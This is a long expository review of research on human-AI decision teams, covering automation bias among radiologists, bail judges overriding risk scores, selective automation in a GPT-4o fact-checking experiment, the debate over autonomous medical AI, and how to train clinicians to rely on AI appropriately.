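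The same calculation applies to disagreements in the clinical studies, if *q* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong. The knee radiologists and the colitis clinicians were about equally bad at spotting the AI's errors, with a *d*′ of 0.33 and 0.34. Only the colitis team was complementary, because the colitis clinicians were right in 55% of disagreements, compared with 44% for the knee radiologists. In the studies with real AI tools, *d*′ was 2.2 for spinal fractures and 1.1 for colorectal lesions.

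The knee study is closer to the typical result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted people's first answers, they accepted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. But the AI was right in most of these disagreements. In every 100 cases, people therefore kept their own answer about 14 times when the AI was right and about 10 times when it was wrong, so human correction failed on average.

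Berger and colleagues compared this with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements without seeing the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Final decisions were 4.45 points more accurate than with ordinary advice.

Berger and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's poor ability to tell right advice from wrong, but their averages suggest that reluctance to change an answer mattered more. The second person was only slightly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, with a *d*′ of roughly 0.5 compared with 0.4, but had no earlier answer to defend. This approach required a second opinion on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set.

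Detecting an AI's error is enough to correct it only for yes-or-no questions. If a diagnosis has ten possibilities, a doctor who correctly doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

### Knowing when one is likely to be wrong

When people disagree with an AI, they can use their own confidence as one cue. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their correct judgments from their wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the *type 2 ROC area*, the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct judgment than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The area is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if sensitivity is perfect.

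Even calibrated confidence has an area of only 0.5 if it is the same in every case.

Suppose two doctors each disagree with an AI on 100 cases. In each set, the doctor is right in 40 cases and the AI is right in the other 60. Both doctors keep their own answer when they feel confident and otherwise accept the AI's. The first doctor feels confident in 30 of the 40 cases where they are right and in 10 of the 60 where they are wrong, and so finishes with 80 right answers. The second feels confident in 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60, and finishes with 50 right answers, fewer than the 60 they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer.

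Campagner and colleagues stress that, besides self-knowledge, human correction depends on knowing where the AI tends to fail, which they call a *theory of machine*. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to an AI's errors. They showed 577 people ten examples of an AI tool drawing diagrams, in which it failed one, three or five times. The participants then bid to use the tool on further tasks, earning 50 cents for each success.

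People who had seen more failures bid less, but the average bid fell only from 27 to 21 cents, while the tool's expected value, based on the success rates they had seen, fell from 45 to 25 cents. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. Still, a general drop in trust makes people reject right and wrong answers alike, without making them better at telling the two apart.

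In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to set exact limits on how much confidence reports can help a team. In their model, a human and an AI each answer yes or no and report a confidence, and a rule combines the two. They claim that no such rule can produce complementarity once the correlation between the members' errors passes a threshold. When both members have the same accuracy, near 50%, the threshold is about equal to that accuracy. They also claim that the gain from complementarity grows with the square root of the difference between the members' metacognitive sensitivity.

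Several of the formulas fail simple checks:

- For two members who answer by tossing separate coins, the formula for the best team accuracy gives 75%. No rule can get more than 50% out of two coins.
- For two members who are both right 80% of the time, the formula for the threshold gives 3.2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this threshold rules nothing out. The text of the paper uses 0.8 instead.
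- The upper limit on the gain is zero if both members have the same sensitivity, but another formula in the paper gives a positive gain in that case. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, too, merging two equally strong signals helps unless they are perfectly correlated.

Guo, Wu and Yiu note that the threshold formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%. This may explain the problem with the threshold of 3.2, but not the one with coin tossers, whose accuracy is exactly 50%. The paper also only sketches its main proofs. Its measure of "metacognitive sensitivity" is how far apart a member's evidence is for positive and negative cases. That measures ordinary skill at the task, which largely determines accuracy, so the model can't show what self-knowledge adds when people are equally skilled.

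Guo, Wu and Yiu's data are more useful than their bounds. Using the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, they found that human-AI pairs with error correlations below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' model, but the exact figures need checking because the analysis reports 4,000 pairs, and the 145 people and 20 AI models it lists could form only 2,900.

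### Experience and resistance to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

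| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the AI was right | Right ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. All three groups also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms that the AI rated correctly. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would have rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly and the inexperienced radiologists about 62%, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

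The experiment compared right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without any. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that real screening systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that nothing was at stake for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

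*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one or two unusual readers could account for much of the difference.

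Trainees showed the same weakness in a study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right, but only 45% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 91% and 89% of cases respectively. They also noticed the problem, giving wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. However, the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and a subtler error might have fooled both groups.

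A much smaller study on autism points the same way. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians and trainees review children's records, with and without software that suggested whether the child was autistic. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. Experience might also make people dismiss good advice, but the numbers are too small to tell. Six of the ten decisions with wrong advice also concerned one child, whose notes mistakenly still said that the child had autism.

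An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Looking critically at the AI's alerts wouldn't help in these cases, because there is no alert to question. The reader has to keep searching the unmarked parts of the image.

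Automation bias may also depend less on the advice coming from a machine than its name suggests. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Evidence from real decisions is rarer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judge received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The law directed judges to consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

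Such overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. A judge may disagree with the algorithm's ranking of defendants, or may agree with the ranking but prefer to release more or fewer people. Also, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues address the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For the second, they rely on the court's schedule, which assigns judges to similar defendants almost at random. Some judges release nearly every defendant below a given risk score. The researchers plot misconduct against release rates across judges for these defendants, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if the court released all of them, as the algorithm would at that cutoff.

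Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, although the second figure is quite uncertain. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have, so on average the judges detained people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

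The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, an example of complementarity in a working court. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges very well. When a judge's predicted misconduct rate, based on the first half of their cases, was one point above the algorithm's, their rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points above it. Better judges didn't override the algorithm less often or have more years of experience. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former police officers tended to do worse. In radiology, experience seemed to protect people against wrong advice, but bail judges may get less useful feedback because they never learn whether detaining a defendant was necessary.

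The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

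These comparisons between judges are less precise than the main result. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as highly skilled if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some who did worse. The main result depends on the extended line and on the assumption that judges pursue the goal the law sets them. It changed little when Angelova and colleagues extended the line in other ways, counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They suggest teaching judges to consider defendants' finances when setting bail, but did not test whether this would improve decisions.

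## Which cases should go to a human at all

An estimated 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. A court or hospital doesn't have to let people overrule the algorithm in every case. With selective automation, as in Vara's mammogram software, the AI decides some cases and people decide the rest.

*Learning to defer*, also known as algorithmic triage, finds the dividing line from data. A system is trained on past cases for which it has the human's answer, the AI's answer and the truth. For each new case, it estimates whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right and assigns the case accordingly. In the hypothetical hospital where the radiologist was better on unusual anatomy and the AI on small clots, the system would learn to route each scan by its type.

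Past records can mislead, because people may behave differently once the system is running. A radiologist who receives only the scans that the AI found hard may look more carefully, or may start to expect more clots. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) presents a method that allows for such reactions.

### Comparing the person with the AI

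The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each case a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. If it decides alone, it answers yes when *x* is above 50% and no otherwise, so

AI's accuracy = the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

*V*(*x*) is the accuracy of a person who sees *x* and then decides. It already includes whatever people do with the number, whether they copy it, ignore it or stop trying, so nobody has to model their reasoning. To get the most cases right, an organisation follows one rule:

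send the case to a person if *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's accuracy, and otherwise let the AI decide

Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V*(*x*) for people who checked facts with the help of GPT-4o. The table gives some of its values.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
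| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 65% | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A person who made ideal use of the AI's advice would be at least as accurate as the AI at every *x*. Automation therefore raises accuracy only where people lose more by using the advice poorly than they gain from their own evidence.

If some errors are worse than others, the organisation compares expected losses instead. When a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from letting the AI decide alone is highest at a probability of one third, so the cases that most need a person tend to lie near there rather than around one half.

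The shape of *V*(*x*) also shows whether the AI should report its exact probability. *V*(*x*) curves upwards across nearly its whole range, so the fact-checkers did best with exact probabilities. If the AI reported only the average, 52.5%, for equal numbers of statements at 24% and 81%, people would be right on about 63% of them, compared with 76% if they saw the exact figures. Vaguer advice can be better if people stop trying whenever the AI seems sure.

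### When the comparison fails

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on *x*, not on the wording of the advice or the mix of cases behind the number. An AI might report 50% for a group of statements because it considers each one equally likely to be true or false. It might also report 50% because it is certain that half are true and half are false but gives only the average. For the assumption to hold, people must do equally well on both groups.

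This assumption can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. Someone with exactly the AI's evidence would be right half the time on the first group and every time on the second. The assumption still holds when people use the AI imperfectly, for example by giving it too little weight or trying less hard when it is confident, as long as their reaction depends only on *x*.

Among the fact-checkers, the correlation between people's unaided probabilities and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlation may be much higher when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, so a hospital would need to measure it before assuming it is low.

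### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for every right answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. After each statement, they learned whether they had been right.

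Agarwal and colleagues used these answers to estimate *V*(*x*) and predict how accurate other arrangements would be. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | First-stage estimate | Second-stage result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
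| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of the statements. Under the best policy, it decides whenever its probability is below 33% or above 69%.

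Every estimate was within 1.6 points of the result, but the method overstated how much advice helps people who decide every case, predicting a gain of 6.2 points when the actual gain was 3.5. This was partly because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people, so unaided people did better than *V*(*x*) implied. People with advice also did somewhat worse in the second stage than in the first.

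A simple form of learning to defer would have predicted people's accuracy with larger errors, because it relies on their record without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the statements by whether the AI rated them probably false, uncertain or probably true. Based on the unaided record, one would expect people to be right on 61% of the probably false statements and 74% of the probably true ones. People who saw the AI's average probability for the group were right on 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% that *V*(*x*) had predicted.

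The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 6 points more accurate than unaided people, so it achieved complementarity. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added just 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's also added little. Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this, and it was right on 75.3% of statements, barely more than the 74.9% for selective automation. But the model used only one number from each person, so we can't tell from this result what a conversation between the person and the AI might have added.

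### Less effort and too much self-confidence

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. This is *effort crowd-out*, in which people do less work because the AI seems to have done it for them. On average, people with AI advice spent about 44 seconds per statement, compared with 48 seconds for people without it.

The drop in effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own evidence 2.7 points less accurate on statements to which the AI assigned a probability below 25%, and hardly changed it on other statements. Most of the loss came from how people used the AI's probability.

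People responded too little to that probability. They could have given the AI too little weight or their own evidence too much, and either mistake would produce the same wrong answers. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how strongly people's stated probabilities moved with each kind of evidence. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Of the statements people called certainly false, 29% were true.

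Unlike the fact-checkers, who mainly gave their own judgment too much weight, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mainly gave the AI too little. In a formula where an ideal user with independent evidence would give each source a weight of 1, the radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. However, the two experiments also used different tasks and AIs, and the analysis of the fact-checkers' overconfidence was not preregistered.

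The radiologists gave the AI about 0.3 times the weight they gave their own evidence, and the fact-checkers gave it about 0.5 times. Yes-or-no answers depend mainly on this ratio, so you could not tell from a log of overrides which mistake someone was making. Feedback may not correct the mistake quickly, because the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, yet *V*(*x*) hardly changed with experience.

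### What a better AI leaves for people

Because *V*(*x*) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a newer AI without running another experiment. They needed only the probabilities it assigned to a sample of 5,000 statements. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in mid-2026, and let it search the web.

Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of the statements sent to people lie near the edge of the range in which people do better, so people would beat Sol on them only narrowly. If people decided everything with Sol's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's accuracy alone.

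These estimates assume that people would react to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. This assumption is less certain when both the person and the AI can search the web, since they may find the same pages. Some of the labels are also wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 had an incorrect or ambiguous label. Such errors in the labels could easily create or hide a gain of 0.4 points.

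### Do people work harder with a weaker AI?

A better AI could make the team less accurate if the human's effort fell steeply enough. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow the AI or spend effort *C* to study an application and be sure of the right answer. A right answer is worth 1, so the recruiter studies the application only if the AI's probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

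Suppose *C* is 0.1. When a weaker AI gives a candidate an 85% chance of being suitable, the recruiter checks and is always right. When a better AI gives the same candidate 92%, the recruiter doesn't check and is wrong 8% of the time. This drop in accuracy is largest when checking guarantees the right answer, as the model assumes.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

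Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. The weaker AI's one-point lead could easily be due to chance, though it was borderline significant on a second measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures.

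The evidence on effort is firmer. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 30 with the 75% AI, and about 20 with the 85% AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, so Collins doubts that accuracy alone explains the difference.

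Recruiters who used the AI that was 85% accurate would have scored more than 10 percentage points higher if they had simply copied its answers. Even recruiters whose AI was almost always right were correct only about 85% of the time. Recruiters lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they could have lost by accepting bad advice. Collins argues that the sensible response in a task like this is to remove the recruiter rather than find ways to keep them alert.

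### Should the AI or the doctor go first?

When a case goes to a person with AI advice, it may matter whose opinion comes first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised both analyses. 27 physicians were randomly assigned to see the AI's analysis first, and 43 to give their own answer first.

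Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 75% appears to come from the first answers of the physicians who later received the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case.

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results and 90% in the paper's summary. Both orders therefore produced augmentation, but neither showed complementarity.

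A second opinion from an AI may also be less independent than it looks. Physicians who went first gave the system their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. If so, its agreement was weak evidence that the physician was right, and a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the physician's answer until the AI has given its own.

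### The case against supervision

The essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that warns against keeping physicians in the loop, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in August 2026. Its authors, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argue as follows:

1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.
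2. Where AI is consistently better than people, adding a person to correct it makes the result worse.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians may lose skill by relying on it.

For the first step, they cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. For the second, they cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and physicians using it had 76%. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

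They blame the losses partly on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts.

The fact-checking experiment supports the second step when people review every case, since they were right less often than the AI alone. But selective automation was right more often than the AI alone, because people decided only the cases where the AI's confidence was low. The evidence against giving physicians some of the cases is therefore much weaker. The estimates for Sol support the essay's prediction in one respect, since a better AI leaves fewer cases in which a person adds anything.

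How much human supervision lowers an AI's score also depends on the design. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. In their study, physicians who started with the customised system's analysis scored only 2 to 5 points below the system alone. However, the two studies tested different physicians, and the earlier trial reported medians.

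Nearly all the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described the case to it than when it received the written case.

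In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients through an online chat. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who could see them. That study is stronger evidence than a simulation, but success in one service doesn't show that an AI can gather the facts everywhere.

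### Reasons to keep a human

**Information the AI lacks.** TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several tasks, including diagnosis from real emergency department records. The model and the physicians both worked only from text, but a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient.

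Sending people the cases on which the AI is unsure can still miss cases where a person knows something the AI doesn't. Meehl's formula would give a high probability that the professor was going to the cinema, so the system would automate the case and nobody who knew about his broken leg would see it. *V*(*x*) is an average over all cases with the same probability, so it can favour automation even when a person would do better on some of them. Staff therefore need a way to take back a case that the AI is about to decide.

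The rule also depends on the AI's calibration, which can fail when the mix of cases changes. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can recalibrate its AI if the change is slow. A sudden change is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI is now right on only 70% of the scans for which it reports 95% confidence. The system keeps automating these scans because the reported confidence is still high, even if radiologists would be right on 85% of them. If no radiologist reads any of them, the hospital may not discover the problem for months. It can catch the problem sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of the automated scans.

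**Accountability.** John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI may surpass doctors at diagnosis, but point out that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials and may want outcomes the trials didn't measure. When a treatment decision departs from the guidelines, someone must answer for it.

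Their argument doesn't depend on physicians being more accurate. Nobody can calculate *V*(*x*) for a treatment choice that has no single right answer. But when later tests can confirm a diagnosis, a hospital that keeps a physician in charge for accountability should know how much accuracy it gives up. Parsons and Rodman also say that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. A physician who signs hundreds of AI reports a day without reading them would take the blame for errors but would not meet that condition.

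## What the models say training should teach

A hospital that keeps clinicians involved in decisions can try to teach them six skills: reading cases without help, judging their own confidence, knowing what evidence the AI has used, giving that evidence the right weight, recognising cases where the AI errs, and staying attentive when the AI's confidence is high. Each skill corresponds to a quantity in the models, so each can have its own exercise and test. The team's accuracy alone wouldn't show which lesson had worked.

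### Skill and confidence

Independent skill is the human's capability *h* in the accuracy formula. Trainees build it by reading past cases without the AI and learning the right answer after each one. Their unaided accuracy on new cases shows whether the practice worked. A trainee who learns to find what the AI already finds adds little to the team, so a course for radiologists who will work with an AI should spend more time on findings the AI tends to miss.

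People also use their confidence to decide whether to take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials when they rated their confidence in their first answer at 1 out of 5, and in 35.9% when they rated it at 5. Using confidence this way is sensible only if confident answers are right more often.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, designed three exercises to improve confidence judgments. People either thought about why their answer might be wrong, treated it as a bet, or received feedback on how their stated confidence compared with their accuracy. To score the result, Ma and colleagues group answers by stated confidence and compute

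calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

For example, a doctor gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. A trainer should also measure metacognitive sensitivity, which the calibration error does not capture. The trainer should take both measurements before the person sees any advice, because advice raises people's confidence in themselves, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports.

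In two studies, better-calibrated people gained more from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Among participants of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The AI raised their accuracy by 0.52 percentage points on average, and by a further 0.49 points for radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better.

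The radiologists' result depends on how calibration is measured. Martin's main measure compares a radiologist's average confidence with their average accuracy, so overconfidence on some scans can cancel underconfidence on others. With the grouped calibration error, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Neither study changed anyone's calibration, so neither shows that a confidence exercise would make people better at using AI.

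### What the AI knows and where it fails

To learn about overlap between their evidence and the AI's, a trainee could list the findings behind their own judgment, see which findings the AI used, cross out the shared ones and then revise their estimate. Testing this skill requires two sets of cases in which the AI reports the same probability, one where its evidence is mostly what the trainee already has and one where it is mostly new. A trainee who understands overlap changes their estimate more when the evidence is new, while one who neglects it makes the same change in both sets. The practical obstacle is that a heat map shows which region influenced an AI's output but not which feature of that region did.

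The trust weight depends partly on how people read the AI's stated confidence, which they can learn to do from experience. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

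For some participants the AI was overconfident, and the best policy was to believe it only when its stated confidence exceeded 75%. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. Li and Steyvers describe what participants believed with a straight line:

log-odds that the AI is right = *c* + *m* × log-odds of its stated confidence

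Here *c* is general trust in the AI and *m* is sensitivity to its confidence. People started with a *c* of about 0.60, so they thought the AI was right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. After each trial, they adjusted both in proportion to how much the outcome surprised them.

The experiment took about nine minutes, and a hospital could build a similar exercise from its own tool's outputs on past cases. The participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's, but clinicians do, so they should record their own probability first, then see the AI's and give a final one. To estimate how much weight clinicians give each source, the trainer can regress their final log-odds on their initial log-odds and the AI's, then compare the results with the ideal weights for that tool.

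Recognising the AI's errors requires knowing where they occur. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between an AI's right and wrong answers its *error boundary*, and a user's idea of that line their *mental model* of the AI. They studied how people learn the error boundary in an online game about finding defective objects on an assembly line. For each object, a worker either accepted the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or had the answer computed. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The right answers were random, so workers could not learn to spot defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

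One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red ones and later small blue ones, and realised only after further losses that colour didn't matter. Workers scored lower when they needed two rules instead of one to describe where Marvin failed, and when the objects had more visible features. They still improved with practice if Marvin erred on only some of the objects a rule described, as long as it was always right on objects outside the rule. When it also erred on 15% of the objects outside the rule, only about half of the workers chose the better action, and practice hardly helped.

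Learning may be easier than that failure suggests. Accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects was worth 4 cents when the advice was always right, but only 1 cent on average when it was right 85% of the time, so workers lost little by being cautious. However, Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which makes learning look easier than it was. A medical AI's errors are probably like those in the hard condition, more common in some groups of patients but present in all of them.

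Trainees may therefore need to be told the pattern. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people studied specially chosen examples, and only about half worked out where the AI failed. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, generate the rules automatically:

1. They collect people's answers to past cases without the AI, and record when people rely on it.
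2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they do now.
3. A language model describes each group in plain words and refines the description by comparing cases inside and outside the group.
4. New users learn these rules before they start work.

The search looks for people's mistakes in using the AI, so it skips a group where the AI often fails if people already ignore the AI there. This saves teaching time, but it also means a rule written for novices may be useless to experts.

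Campagner and colleagues recommend that training include examples of AI errors and simulated disagreements. The natural test is a set of new disagreements without feedback, scored by *d*′ and by the share of overrides that are right. That share depends on how often the AI errs, so the test must contain errors at the rate found in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance that combines telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Because someone may spot an error and still defer to the AI, a trainer can measure the two separately by asking trainees whether they think the AI is right before asking for their decision.

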